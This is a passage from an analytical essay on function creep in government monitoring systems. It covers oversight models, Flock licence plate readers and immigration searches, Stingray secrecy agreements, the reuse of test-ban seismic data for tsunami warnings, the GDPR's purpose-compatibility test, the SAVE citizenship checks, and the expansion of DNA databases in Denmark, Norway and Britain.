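*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, to find violations and deter others. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and seek a remedy, then waits for complaints.

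According to Johnson's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003), McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress mostly relied on fire alarms, although a later study of domestic policy found more patrolling. Fire alarms suit busy legislators because other people do the watching and legislators can take credit for responding to complaints.

People can object to a new use of monitoring data only if they know about it. A resident whose water bill doubles will complain to a councillor. But if the benefits office looks through her water meter readings and finds nothing, she never hears about it, so she can't complain.

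Suppose police search a plate database 100,000 times in a year, and 1,000 of the searches are improper. If each driver affected has a 1 in 10,000 chance of learning about the search, there is about a 10% chance that any of them finds out. An inspector who reads 300 searches chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one improper search. She still has to recognise it as improper, which is hard if the officer entered "investigation" as the reason.

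Intelligence agencies are an extreme case. Grossman and Simon (2008) argue in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* that fire alarms work badly for secret programmes because few outsiders can raise one. Their example is the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails, which came under close public and congressional scrutiny only after The New York Times revealed it in 2005. Secrecy weakens patrols too. In 1992 Mary Sturtevant, a Senate Intelligence Committee staffer, wrote that the committee depended especially on information from the agencies it was supposed to oversee (FAS, *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, 2013).

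Some legislators avoid learning about the programs they oversee. When the CIA's director tried to give Senator John Stennis a full account of operations abroad in 1973, Stennis replied that he didn't want to know, according to Johnson. Bendix (2016) describes a similar failure over phone and email surveillance. The Obama administration offered every member of Congress the essential facts in classified briefings, but Congress mostly ignored the briefings. It debated renewing the surveillance powers on false premises until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents in 2013. Giving legislators access to information therefore does little for oversight if they don't read it or can't discuss it with anyone who would object.

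### How expansion stays out of sight

Officials can avoid a public debate by avoiding a vote, as Denver's mayor did by keeping the city's cameras running through a free extension. Others use money that legislators are not watching. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) describes a Texas Tribune investigation which found that a state agency had secretly used $30 million from a car insurance tax to pay for a large network of Flock cameras.

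Suppliers also run undisclosed trials. *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* (Stanley, 2026) reports that Flock shared data with Customs and Border Protection through one, which it has since ended. In July 2026 the Los Angeles police commissioners voted to require public input and a commission vote on any new plate reader contract. Such a rule could still miss a free trial unless the city treats it as a contract.

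Confidentiality agreements can hide a system from judges as well as councillors. The best-documented agreements concern Stingrays, phone-tracking devices that manufacturers needed a federal licence to sell. According to a 2016 congressional report quoted by FedScoop, the FBI required state and local police to sign a non-disclosure agreement as a condition of approving sales.

Techdirt's *FBI Says It Has No Idea Why Law Enforcement Agencies Are Following* (2015) shows that one of these agreements barred the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, from telling a court anything about the equipment beyond the evidence obtained with it. The FBI could also seek to have a case dismissed to prevent disclosure. The public learned the full terms only after the New York Civil Liberties Union won a lawsuit, according to MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last*.

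The FBI said in 2015 that dropping cases was a last resort and that it had never invoked the provision. Local prosecutors still made large concessions to protect the secret. Privacy SOS reports that in a Florida armed robbery case, a man who faced years in prison got six months' probation after his lawyer demanded evidence about the device.

According to the ACLU, an FBI agent justified the secrecy in an Arizona court case by saying that disclosure would reveal sensitive police capabilities. This is a reasonable argument for protecting technical details, but the agreement treated even the equipment's existence as sensitive, and a council cannot ask how its police use a device it does not know they own.

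The FBI may have relaxed the policy. Records that the ACLU obtained contain no sign that the FBI still imposed these agreements after 2018 on police who bought their own devices, although in 2020 it required them from police who used the FBI's. The agreements are strong evidence that police can keep a technique out of court for years, but weak evidence of function creep, because they don't show whether police began using Stingrays for new purposes.

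Changing software settings can widen a system without a new contract or law. Police agencies in California opted in to sharing their Flock data with other states, and officers elsewhere then searched California's cameras on behalf of ICE. *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* reports that experts told 404 Media this sharing was illegal. Suppliers can change the options too. Stanley points out that the privacy differences between plate reader companies follow from corporate strategy, so a company can change its approach at any time.

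A government may not need secrecy if the change is technical enough. Sweden's 2015 safeguard rollback was public, but it was the kind of legalistic amendment few people follow.

### What happened when the search logs came out

When the public learned from the Danville log in May 2025 that local police were searching Flock's network on ICE's behalf, some cities reacted within weeks. Stanley listed several examples that August. Austin decided not to renew its Flock contract. Evanston, Illinois, cut off access for police from other states. Richmond had agreed to share plate data with the federal firearms agency but stopped when it learned that the agency had made immigration searches. Councillors in Syracuse, New York, demanded to know how police around the country had searched the city's data 4.4 million times.

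Much of this information was not new. The ACLU of Northern California reported in 2019 that ICE was asking friendly local officers to search Motorola's database. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had also told Vice News that the company could not stop immigration searches in states where they were legal, a remark Stanley quoted in a 2022 paper warning that ICE might use Flock. Most of the cancellations came years later. Stanley attributes the stronger reaction in 2025 partly to the Trump administration's deportation campaign, which made the consequences more serious. Exposure seems to have been much more effective once many people disliked what it revealed.

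By the summer of 2026, people were also objecting to misuse and mistakes. Axios reports that an officer in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, had used plate readers more than 40 times to track a former partner. In Los Angeles, an inspector general found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. These cases are not function creep, so cancellations cannot all be counted as responses to wider use. The Los Angeles police, for instance, declined to renew mainly because of a dispute over who would own the data.

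The opposition crossed party lines. Lago Vista, a Texas community that Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously to end its contract. In August 2026 Florida's transport department barred plate readers from state highways, after Governor Ron DeSantis said people's car journeys were none of the government's business. Three days earlier, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had blocked state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Both restrictions were executive actions, so a later governor could probably lift them without the legislature.

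### Counting the cancellations

The largest count comes from Secure Justice, a privacy group in Oakland, California. According to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), the group found that 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026.

Other counts are lower. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports an ACLU count of more than 55 in the year to July 2026. The campaign group DeFlock counted about 100 places by late August, according to *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (MPR News, 2026). These figures cover different periods and actions. DeFlock includes places that rejected a deal before they had any cameras. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and contracts that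 customers chose not to renew, and it dates each action by the vote or announcement, which may come well before the cameras are switched off.

In Plymouth, for example, Flock's cameras were still up a month after the city cancelled its contract, and the police chief unplugged them himself. Feder (2026) reports in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that the company would not say when it would remove the cameras.

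Flock claims about 5,000 police customers, so even 214 departures would equal about 4% of that number. Langley told NPR in August that Flock would gain seven times as many customers in 2026 as it lost. At that ratio, it would need 630 new customers for the August departures alone. If he is right, Flock's network is growing while hundreds of towns leave it.

The reaction pushed Flock to strengthen some safeguards. In August 2026 it made its misuse detection mandatory for all customers and cut its default storage period from 30 days to a week in some places. It also said departments could limit other agencies' searches of their data to certain types of offence. Stanley objects that this measure still depends on what officers type in the "reason" field.

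### Did the wider use stop or move?

These events could mean that exposure reverses function creep, because voters make officials give up unpopular uses. They could also mean that exposure only displaces it, and that the same searches continue through another supplier or channel.

Several cities gave up plate readers altogether, which supports the first reading. Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its Flock readers and said it would not hire another company (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). Albany, California, let its Flock contract end and rejected a Motorola contract for fewer cameras (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 to stop using plate readers (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). Columbus, Ohio, will stop on 25 December 2026, when its contract expires (Focal News,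 2026, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*).

Other cities, including Denver and Longmont in Colorado, switched to Flock's competitors. Axon's chief executive told investors that a significant number of police agencies wanted to do the same. Matthew Guariglia of EFF described this to NPR as "replacing one color of camera for another".

But a new supplier does not necessarily bring back the old uses. Denver's contract with Axon cut the storage period from 30 days to 21, restricted sharing and banned federal access to the data. The contract blocked the use that residents had objected to while letting police keep the one the city had wanted. Stanley thinks Denver could probably have got the same terms from any supplier.

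A city that moved from Flock to Motorola without such terms could be worse off, because ICE has a contract that lets it search Motorola's database directly, whereas with Flock it has to ask a local officer. Stanley therefore recommends that cities and states write limits into law, which would still apply if the supplier changed. Axon has lobbied against state regulation of plate readers and against local laws that require openness about surveillance technology.

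The evidence for displacement is stronger at the federal level. The Atlantic reported in November 2026, eighteen months after the Danville log came out, that ICE was sharply increasing its use of Flock cameras. When a city cancels, its cameras leave the network, but ICE can still ask officers elsewhere to search the rest. Federal agencies can also use HIDTA's copies of local plate data, which are much harder for residents to see than a camera on a pole.

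People may have turned against Flock because its cameras are visible. Guariglia suggests that once people know what the cameras look like, they notice how many there are. Centres that combine plate readers with face recognition, drones and other tools have drawn almost no large-scale protest, although Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, considers them a greater threat to privacy.

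To tell whether immigration searches declined or moved to another system after a city cancelled its contract, researchers would need to count them across all suppliers and federal databases before and after the cancellation. That is becoming harder because Flock has reduced the information in the logs that first made these searches public.

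## The view that wider use is often legitimate

Defenders of wider use argue that a new purpose is often a sensible way to use a system the public has already paid for, and that a rule treating every new purpose as suspect also does harm. When a city switches off its license plate readers, for example, it stops helping ICE but also loses a way to find stolen cars. Defenders say critics of function creep tend to overlook that loss.

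### Data that many people can use at once

Unlike most goods, data is non-rival, which means that one person's use doesn't leave less for everyone else. If a household drinks a litre of water, nobody else can drink it, but the town's engineers and its housing office can both use the same meter readings.

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built an economic model around this property. In its simplest form, a firm's output depends on its labour and its data:

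output = labour × data^η

The exponent η (eta) measures how strongly output depends on data. Suppose it is 0.1, and ten firms hold equal amounts of equally useful data. A firm that gains access to all ten collections can produce about 26% more with the same staff, because 10^0.1 is about 1.26. All ten firms can have this gain at the same time, because they can use the same data at once, whereas they would have to take turns with shared delivery vans.

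Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer. A hospital can train it on images from its own patients, but the software would probably save more lives if it learned from every hospital's images. They conclude that sharp government limits on firms' use of data would protect privacy but might cause an even larger loss.

The same reasoning applies to the water meters. Suppose that, for $5,000 a year, the council could check the readings for elderly residents who live alone and have used no water for a day. If it refused because the meters are only for finding leaks, it would save nothing on the meters and find no more leaks. The benefit goes beyond economies of scope within the town's own system, because a hospital or charity could also use a copy of the data.

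But Jones and Tonetti also found that firms that own data may not respect privacy enough, so their model does not imply that whoever holds data should use it freely. The outcome was close to ideal when consumers owned the data and could weigh their privacy against the price a buyer offered. A resident has no such choice when the benefits office asks the water department for her readings. The model also leaves out some harms, such as insurers using data to turn away people with health risks.

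### Later needs and later voters

A purpose written at the start reflects what people knew at the time. If the council could never depart from that purpose, it could not use the readings to manage an unforeseen drought. A strict rule would also encourage the next council to describe its purpose so broadly that it excluded nothing, much as Oklahoma officials did in their grant applications.

Voters may also want the new use, as the majority did in Volokh's street camera example. People who accepted the first system only because of its limits have a fair claim to a new debate, but not necessarily a right to block the new use.

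### Test-ban data for tsunami warnings

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear test explosions. A worldwide network of monitoring stations checks for them, partly by recording vibrations in the ground and sound in the oceans. On 26 December 2004, 78 of these stations detected the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning*. The network's data centre in Vienna sent data to subscribing governments in near real time. India, one of the worst-hit countries, could not receive the data because it had not signed the treaty.

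The states that had signed the treaty ran the network through a preparatory commission, which discussed the new use openly at a special session in March 2005. Some feared that the organisation would turn into a disaster warning service. Others argued that the treaty allowed it to give data only to member states. Brazil and Argentina objected that a continuous supply of data would give the United States one less reason to ratify the treaty. Most other members were not persuaded by this objection.

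The commission first agreed to a trial, in a decision published by the CTBTO (2005), the organisation set up to run the network. The commission specified that the contribution "must not divert or change" the work of building the verification system. Staff had to examine whether the data was useful and timely, and report on the legal basis, the cost and confidentiality. In November 2006 the commission approved a permanent supply of the data.

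Under the CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007), UNESCO must approve each warning centre, and the agreement ends immediately if UNESCO withdraws its approval. The centre may use the data only for tsunami warnings and may not pass it on. Countries that host auxiliary seismic stations decide whether to share data from those stations.

Test-ban verification keeps priority, and the commission does not guarantee that the data will be reliable or arrive on time. Either side can leave with three months' notice. If the treaty enters into force, its members will review the arrangement.

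A confidential staff paper put the minimum cost at $250,000 a year, about 0.24% of the organisation's $105 million budget for 2005. By December 2025, 23 warning centres in 22 countries had signed agreements. The CTBTO, which supplies the data, says the data can provide up to three minutes of lead time, which could matter a great deal to people on a beach.

The change also came in steps. In 2002 the commission had released older seismic data to a British research centre, and people were already discussing whether the network could warn aircraft about volcanic eruptions. A series of small extensions therefore does not by itself show function creep.

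### The EU's test of compatible purposes

European law has a test for when a new use of personal data is acceptable. Under Article 6(4) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), an organisation can reuse data for another purpose if the person consents, or if a law permits it and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests. Otherwise the organisation must consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, taking into account at least the five factors the article lists.

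Earthquake readings are not personal data, so the test does not legally apply to the tsunami agreements. It can still be applied by analogy, with the treaty's signatories in place of the people whose data is reused. The benefits office's use of the water readings is a useful comparison.

| Factor | Test-ban data for tsunami warnings | Water readings for benefit checks |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Link between the purposes | Different aims, but both depend on detecting and locating seismic events quickly | Little link between leaks and who lives at an address |
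| (b) Context and relationship | The signatories run the network and chose the new use | Residents depend on the town for water and heard only about leaks |
| (c) Nature of the data | Signals from the ground and sea, which some states consider confidential | Daily habits inside the home |
| (d) Possible consequences | Earlier warnings, at a small cost to the organisation | Claimants may lose benefits, some of them wrongly |
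| (e) Safeguards | One permitted use, approved recipients and no passing on | None that residents know of |

The tsunami use does well on every factor except perhaps the first, the link between the purposes. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* quotes a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice required this link to be "concrete, coherent and sufficiently close". A lawyer could argue that nuclear tests and tsunamis have no such link, even though the same instruments detect both. The court also said that reuse must not depart from people's legitimate expectations, and the benefits check looks weakest on this requirement.

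The regulation does not specify how much weight to give each factor, and the organisation that wants to reuse the data makes the first assessment. The DEA similarly judged for itself that other police purposes were compatible with its own. If the benefits check failed the test, the council could still ask parliament for a law permitting the check. The test therefore allows some new purposes, while others need a legislature's approval.

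Legislatures can also declare in advance that whole categories of reuse are compatible with the original purpose. In 2025 the UK added Article 8A to the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). Under this article, reuse for research, public archives and statistics is automatically compatible, subject to safeguards. So is reuse for a list of other purposes, which ministers can extend with Parliament's approval.

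The EU is considering a similar change for research. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the original proposal defined research so broadly that companies could use it to justify commercial work such as AI development. A later compromise text, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the automatic approval but required research to be independent and serve the public interest. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their position in October 2026 but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

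### Systems built for many functions

Kornweitz objects to treating changes of use as exceptions and calls function creep the "modus operandi" of any algorithmic system. He argues that a system's technical ability does not determine its purpose. For example, software that recognises tents in satellite images can estimate how many people live in a refugee camp. An aid agency could use that estimate to plan food deliveries, or an army could use it to plan an attack.

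Kornweitz also doubts that engineers can solve the problem by building purpose limits into software. The law scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou proposed that police prediction systems pause when a new use might be incompatible with the original purpose and wait for a person to check it. Kornweitz replies that a pause can hurt people, such as those who need the system to process their data before they can get documents.

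Kornweitz's claim that repurposing is normal lets defenders of wider use argue that a system has not malfunctioned when its function changes. They cannot claim his support, though, because he thinks people should expect repurposing to infringe rights. If he is right that repurposing is normal, it makes sense to agree on how to approve new uses before anyone buys the system.

One of his examples shows both the value and the danger of reuse. A health algorithm in the United States used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed. Less money was spent on Black patients, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than it gave equally ill white patients. Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer discovered this by using the system to study its bias, a purpose it was not built for. But the bias came from treating spending records as a measure of illness.

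### When the data does not suit the new purpose

In a Dutch article, J.E.J. Prins calls function creep an inherent feature of innovation but warns that reusing data can reduce its quality, a risk that gets little attention.

The US immigration service runs SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which government agencies use to check people's immigration status. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*, fewer than a dozen states had agreements to check voters with it before 2025. The Trump administration then expanded it to cover the citizenship of all Americans, partly by adding Social Security records. Almost half the states have since signed up, so many elected officials evidently wanted the wider use.

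According to PolitiFact, the Social Security Administration has historically relied on people to report a change of citizenship in person, so its records may still list someone who became a citizen years ago as a noncitizen. The error probably makes little difference to pension payments, but it matters a lot when the records are used to decide who can vote.

Even a very low error rate can be too high if officials are looking for something rare. Suppose a check catches 90% of non-citizens and wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000:

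| | Benefit applicants | Registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Non-citizens among them | 10,000 | 50 |
| Non-citizens flagged | 9,000 | 45 |
| Citizens wrongly flagged | 9 | 100 |
| **Share of flags that are wrong** | **0.1%** | **69%** |

These numbers are hypothetical, but the total share of voters flagged, 0.0145%, is close to what the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, reports for recent reviews in Texas (0.015%) and Louisiana (0.014%). The real share of wrong flags could be higher or lower.

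The immigration service told PolitiFact that it manually checks flagged people who say they are citizens before it returns the results to a state. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the accuracy of the service's manual reviews fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and that the government cut its target to 97%. At the system's scale, this error rate means thousands of citizens have to prove their citizenship again.

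Experts told ProPublica that officials could use the Social Security data to help confirm that large numbers of voters are citizens, but should not use it to conclude that someone is not a citizen. The records tend to miss people who have become citizens, so a record that lists someone as a citizen is more trustworthy than one that does not.

The way the government expanded SAVE also drew objections. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that the government had not given the public the notice that privacy law requires. In June 2026 the judge barred use of the expanded system, finding that Congress had expressly prohibited this kind of centralised data (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). A lawyer for the Department of Homeland Security accused the left of obstructing a solution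 to problems it insists do not exist. In September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the system again for now (NPR, 2026, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*), but its order does not make the records more accurate.

Under the tsunami agreements, the states that approved the warnings also paid for the data, and people on their coasts benefited. SAVE's errors, by contrast, mainly affect naturalised citizens, who had little say in the change.

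### Telling authorised reuse from function creep

A new use can be lawful, popular and beneficial and still have arrived through function creep, because Koops's definition concerns a change in kind that people fail to recognise. These questions help to tell the two apart, and to judge whether an authorised use is also a fair one:

- Did the people who approved the new use discuss it as a change of purpose, as the treaty's signatories did, or as routine administration?
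- Could the people being monitored, or their representatives, have refused?
- Did anyone other than the organisation that wanted the data judge whether the purposes were compatible?
- Does the approval say which uses remain forbidden, and who may receive the data?
- Has anyone tested whether the data is accurate enough for the new decision, including how many of the people it flags would be flagged wrongly?
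- Who bears the cost of a mistake, and can they correct it before they lose a benefit or a vote?
- Can the new use end without shutting down the original system?

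## Where the explanations disagree and what the cases show

The five explanations of function creep are mostly compatible. An agency can want a new use, find that existing data makes it cheap, and benefit from a lack of oversight. But the explanations lead to conflicting predictions on four questions.

Police DNA databases are a good test of these predictions. They hold genetic profiles of people and of traces from crime scenes, and software looks for matches between the two. Several European countries started with a small database for the most serious crimes and widened it in steps, so researchers can often tell whether police practice or the law changed first.

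### Four disagreements

If cheap data is enough to cause function creep, a new use should appear soon after its cost falls, in every office with access to the data. If an agency must also want the new use, that use should start where officials have a problem to solve, and some offices should ignore it however cheap it becomes.

People also disagree about who starts an expansion. If agencies seek new uses for a system, we would expect officials to change their practice first and legislators to approve the change later. If politicians assign the new uses, we would expect the law to change first, and officials may be slow to follow.

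A crisis may cause a monitoring system to expand, or it may only affect when the expansion happens. If crises cause expansion, countries that avoid them should not expand their systems. If crises only affect the timing, officials should already have had plans to expand, and countries without a crisis should have similar systems a few years later.

The last disagreement is over whether publicity stops function creep or only delays it. If publicity stops it, we would expect officials to drop a use permanently once people learn about it, rather than bring the same use back through another law, agency or supplier.

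### Burglary on Bornholm

Denmark opened its DNA database in July 2000 for crimes such as murder, rape and arson. Politicians had debated it for six years without mentioning burglary, but its first matches, about six months after it opened, involved burglars.

Bøge and Lauritsen's historical study, *Reassembling surveillance creep* (2017), traces how this happened. It uses actor-network theory, which treats people, laws and technologies as "actors" that have to fit together before a new practice can work. In autumn 2000 the police on Bornholm, a Danish island, wanted to stop a wave of burglaries. Older DNA tests had needed a visible amount of blood or semen, but a new technique could produce a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt or a bottle, which burglars often left behind. The law did not let police register people charged with burglary, but it did let them store unidentified profiles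 from any crime scene.

The Bornholm police therefore had traces from burglaries added to the database. When they charged someone with burglary, they took a blood sample and compared it with the stored traces, but did not register the sample. In early 2001 one suspect's sample matched four traces, and the police eventually charged him with 44 counts of burglary and theft.

Most other police districts then copied the method. In Copenhagen, police collected cigarette butts and bottles during raids on hash markets to link dealers to the stalls they had abandoned. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all other profiles combined.

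In 2005, Denmark's parliament allowed police to add to their DNA database anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. Anker, Doleac and Landersø found in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* that the share of charged people who were in the database rose from 4% in May 2005 to almost 40% that October.

This sequence supports the view that agencies seek new uses, because police practice changed more than four years before the law did. Politicians were also active. Statewatch's *A quarter million Danes may end up in DNA-register* reports that the justice minister, Lene Espersen, proposed the expansion when the register held 2,270 named people, and that the head of parliament's legal affairs committee welcomed it. On Koops's definition, the function creep happened before 2005, and the new law was an open decision that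 largely accepted the result.

The evidence that cheap data drives function creep is mixed. Every district could have used the new technique and the gap in the law, but the practice began in one that was trying to solve a burglary problem, which suggests that motive mattered. But the database was only a few months old at the time, and other districts, which presumably also had burglaries, joined in once they saw the method work. They may have lacked the idea more than the motive. The five explanations barely cover the effect of a successful example.

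The new use continued in Denmark despite publicity, and the case of the burglar with 44 counts probably helped it spread. Parliament expanded the existing database despite a mistake made with it that Statewatch reported. Police had questioned a man about a killing because of DNA at the scene, although he had been in their custody at the time of the crime.

Cole (2013) offers a likely reason in *De-Neutralizing Identification*. He argues, much as Naarttijärvi does for Sweden, that expanding a DNA database is popular only when voters think it will apply to other people, in this case criminals. Proposals to register everyone usually fail, as three bills for a universal fingerprint database did in the United States between 1935 and 1943. This may also explain why many American towns reacted so differently to Flock, whose cameras record every driver.

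Anker and colleagues write that before 2005, police collected traces from lesser crimes only when they suspected a link to a serious one. This is hard to reconcile with the number of burglary profiles that Bøge and Lauritsen report, and Bøge and Lauritsen give the more detailed history of how police used the database.

Anker and colleagues' main finding supports the view that wider use can be legitimate. They compared people charged before the 2005 reform with people charged after it, leaving out the summer months, when police were short of staff and sampling kits. Being in the database reduced reoffending within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%. Parliament could not have known this when it voted, so the result helps justify the expansion but does not explain why Parliament approved it.

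### Connecting Europe's databases

Danish police had also begun to use the database for other countries' investigations. By 2004 they were storing a couple of hundred profiles from unsolved crimes abroad, and one exchange linked a Danish man to a murder in Norway. In May 2005 seven countries meeting in Prüm, Germany, agreed to let one another's police search their DNA databases automatically. A 2008 EU decision required every member state to do the same by August 2011.

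The network had a legal mandate, data that police had already collected, and forces that wanted to share it. But only 13 member states were exchanging DNA data by March 2012, according to Jones's *Complex, technologically fraught and expensive*. Denmark received permission to start in November 2016, according to the European Parliament's *Automated data exchange with regard to DNA data in Denmark* (2016).

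Bøge and Lauritsen attribute the delay to a lack of "alignment" between the actors. Some countries had no DNA database, and some governments could not find a majority to change their laws. National profiles covered only partly overlapping sections of the genome, which made false matches more likely when police compared huge numbers of profiles. Above all, many countries had built their own software, which could not communicate with other countries' systems and was slow and expensive to replace. Each of the 27 member states needed a separate connection to each of the other 26, which Jones counts as 702 interfaces.

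Most of these obstacles were costs and technical problems, so the delay supports the view that cheap data matters. On Bornholm, police took only months to adopt a new use that needed just some extra samples and laboratory tests. The Prüm network required new software and sometimes new laws, and Denmark took more than eight years to join after the EU decision. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Bornholm change depended on one police district and Prüm depended on 27 governments.

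"Alignment" is also hard to test. If a new use spreads, a researcher can conclude that the actors were aligned, and if it stalls, that they were not. Bøge and Lauritsen's method is good for finding everything that had to be in place, but less useful for predicting which system will widen next.

The cost delayed the network but did not stop it. By March 2019, 24 member states were fully operational, according to Granja (2019). Norway, which is outside the EU, decided in 2009 to take part but was still not operational when Toom (2018) reviewed the network for the European Parliament in *Cross-Border Exchange and Comparison of Forensic DNA Data*.

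In some countries, politicians assigned the new task before police had a system for it. The 2008 EU decision required every member state to have a DNA database. Ireland had no working database, and its 2010 bill to create one listed the EU obligation among its main purposes. The bill had to start again after a change of government.

A system may also be used little for its assigned purpose. Toom cites a Dutch study that found fewer than 10% of the network's matches were used in criminal proceedings. Investigators may not have wanted the information enough to follow it up, but Toom also mentions differences between legal systems and matches with victims or passers-by.

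### Norway's attempt to govern expansion

Dahl and Sætnan took the Norwegian DNA database as their main case and used England and Wales to suggest where it might be heading. They drew on government documents, public and parliamentary debates, and interviews. But they say their article is not "data-driven", so it is better evidence of how function creep can happen than of how often it happens.

Their explanation, as Bøge and Lauritsen summarise it, is that users are creative, people can interpret a technology's purpose in more than one way, and moral attitudes shift once the technology is in place. If attitudes do shift, weak visibility matters less, because people may see an expansion clearly and no longer object to it.

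Norway's main reform took effect on 1 September 2008. According to a report on the government's website, regjeringen.no, the reform widened the power to take samples from people suspected of imprisonable offences and to store their profiles, and it encouraged police to use their sampling powers more intensively. In Norway the government was pushing the police to do more, whereas on Bornholm the police had acted first.

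Norwegians discussed the expansion in public, but often with bad information. In *Tallenes tale*, Dahl and Lomell examined the use of statistics in debates about DNA databases and video surveillance. Persuasive but faulty figures showing impressive effects played an important role early in both debates. Public debate gives people a chance to object, but they may not do so if they believe inflated claims about the benefits.

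Dahl and Sætnan asked which safeguards would make function creep governable, a more modest aim than preventing it. In the doctoral thesis *DNA* (2009), which includes the article, Dahl drew on interviews with lawyers, police and expert witnesses and called for more transparency and "continuing critical watchfulness".

Norway did get some of this scrutiny. Bioteknologirådet, the country's biotechnology advisory board, explains in *Nye DNA metoder i politiet* (2018) that the data protection authority asked for evidence of what DNA was achieving. Dahl and Lomell evaluated the reform in 2013 and found several shortcomings, but concluded that DNA had strengthened legal protection overall by helping police solve cases and clear suspects. They thought the police could use DNA tests better and more often.

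The evaluation came five years after the reform, too late to inform the original decision. In Norway, two researchers who had criticised the early statistics looked closely at the results and supported wider use. This matters for the dispute about publicity because both sides expect scrutiny to work against a new use.

### A court reverses an expansion in Britain

By 2008 Britain kept DNA profiles from people who had been arrested but never convicted. Cole recalls that many scholars, including himself, expected other countries to follow. The British courts had already rejected a challenge from two people who wanted their records deleted. They were a boy who had been arrested for robbery at 11 and acquitted, and Michael Marper, whose prosecution for harassment had ended without a trial.

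In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* that this blanket retention violated the right to private life, and Britain had to change its policy. The ruling shows that a court can undo an expansion even when it is public, useful to the police and popular with politicians.

Cole's reading of the judgment suggests that function creep itself weakened the government's case. He thinks two newer uses of DNA turned the court against the British policy: familial searching, in which police look for near matches to find a suspect's relatives, and predicting traits such as ethnicity from a trace. If Cole is right, adding uses to a system can make a reversal more likely, which none of the five explanations predicts.

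In *HR-2019-1226-A* (2019), however, the Supreme Court of Norway quotes the country's director of public prosecutions, who found the ruling of only limited relevance to Norwegian rules. The British cases had ended in an acquittal and dropped charges, and he saw nothing in the ruling that barred registering anyone sentenced to imprisonment, whatever the offence.

### How far the cases can rank the drivers

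A single case can show that a driver is not sufficient, if the driver was present and the system did not widen, or not necessary, if the system widened without it. Police on Bornholm started using the database against burglars without a national emergency, so a crisis is not necessary. Weak visibility is not necessary either, because Denmark and Norway both expanded their databases through public legislation.

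| Driver | Type | Evidence that it acts | Evidence that it is not sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment that seeks new uses | Motive | Police used plate readers bought with counterterrorism money to find stolen cars, though they may have planned this from the start | Cook County abandoned Project Shield after spending more than $45 million |
| Agencies that widen their missions | Motive | Bornholm's police turned the DNA database on burglary before parliament allowed them to register burglars | The Prüm network stalled although police already wanted to exchange profiles |
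| Data that is cheap to query | Opportunity | Local police searched Flock's network for ICE at almost no cost | Searches labelled "immigration" began only after January 2025, though searching had been about as easy before |
| Adjacent threats that invite extension | Opportunity | Sweden's government cited a narrow terrorism law to support a much broader one | Swedish committees refused similar extensions in 1988 and 1989 |
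| Weak public visibility | Missing brake | Some cities restricted Flock searches within weeks of learning about them | Police hid Stingrays for years without clear signs of new purposes |

Case studies cannot rank all five drivers by importance. Five drivers, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the cases here cover only a few. The drivers also tend to occur together. Bornholm's police, for example, had a burglary problem, a better DNA test and a gap in the law in the same autumn. Researchers mostly study systems that grew, so they miss many agencies that, as Wilson argued, turn down new tasks.

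Some drivers may also work only in combination, as motive and ease of searching seem to have done in the Flock searches for ICE. If so, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of those searches each one caused.

The cases suggest, if only roughly, that motive best explains which new use appears and where it starts, while cost helps explain how quickly it spreads. The evidence for investment as a separate cause is the weakest, because its effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary demand for a useful system.

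Ranking the drivers properly would require one to change while the others stayed the same. Denmark's 2005 reform was sudden enough for Anker and colleagues to measure its effect on crime, but it would not separate the drivers. The same law lengthened the list of offences, dropped the rule that a profile had to be essential to a particular investigation, and made sampling cheaper by letting police do it instead of medical staff.

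## What AI chip tracking would collect, and who would hold it

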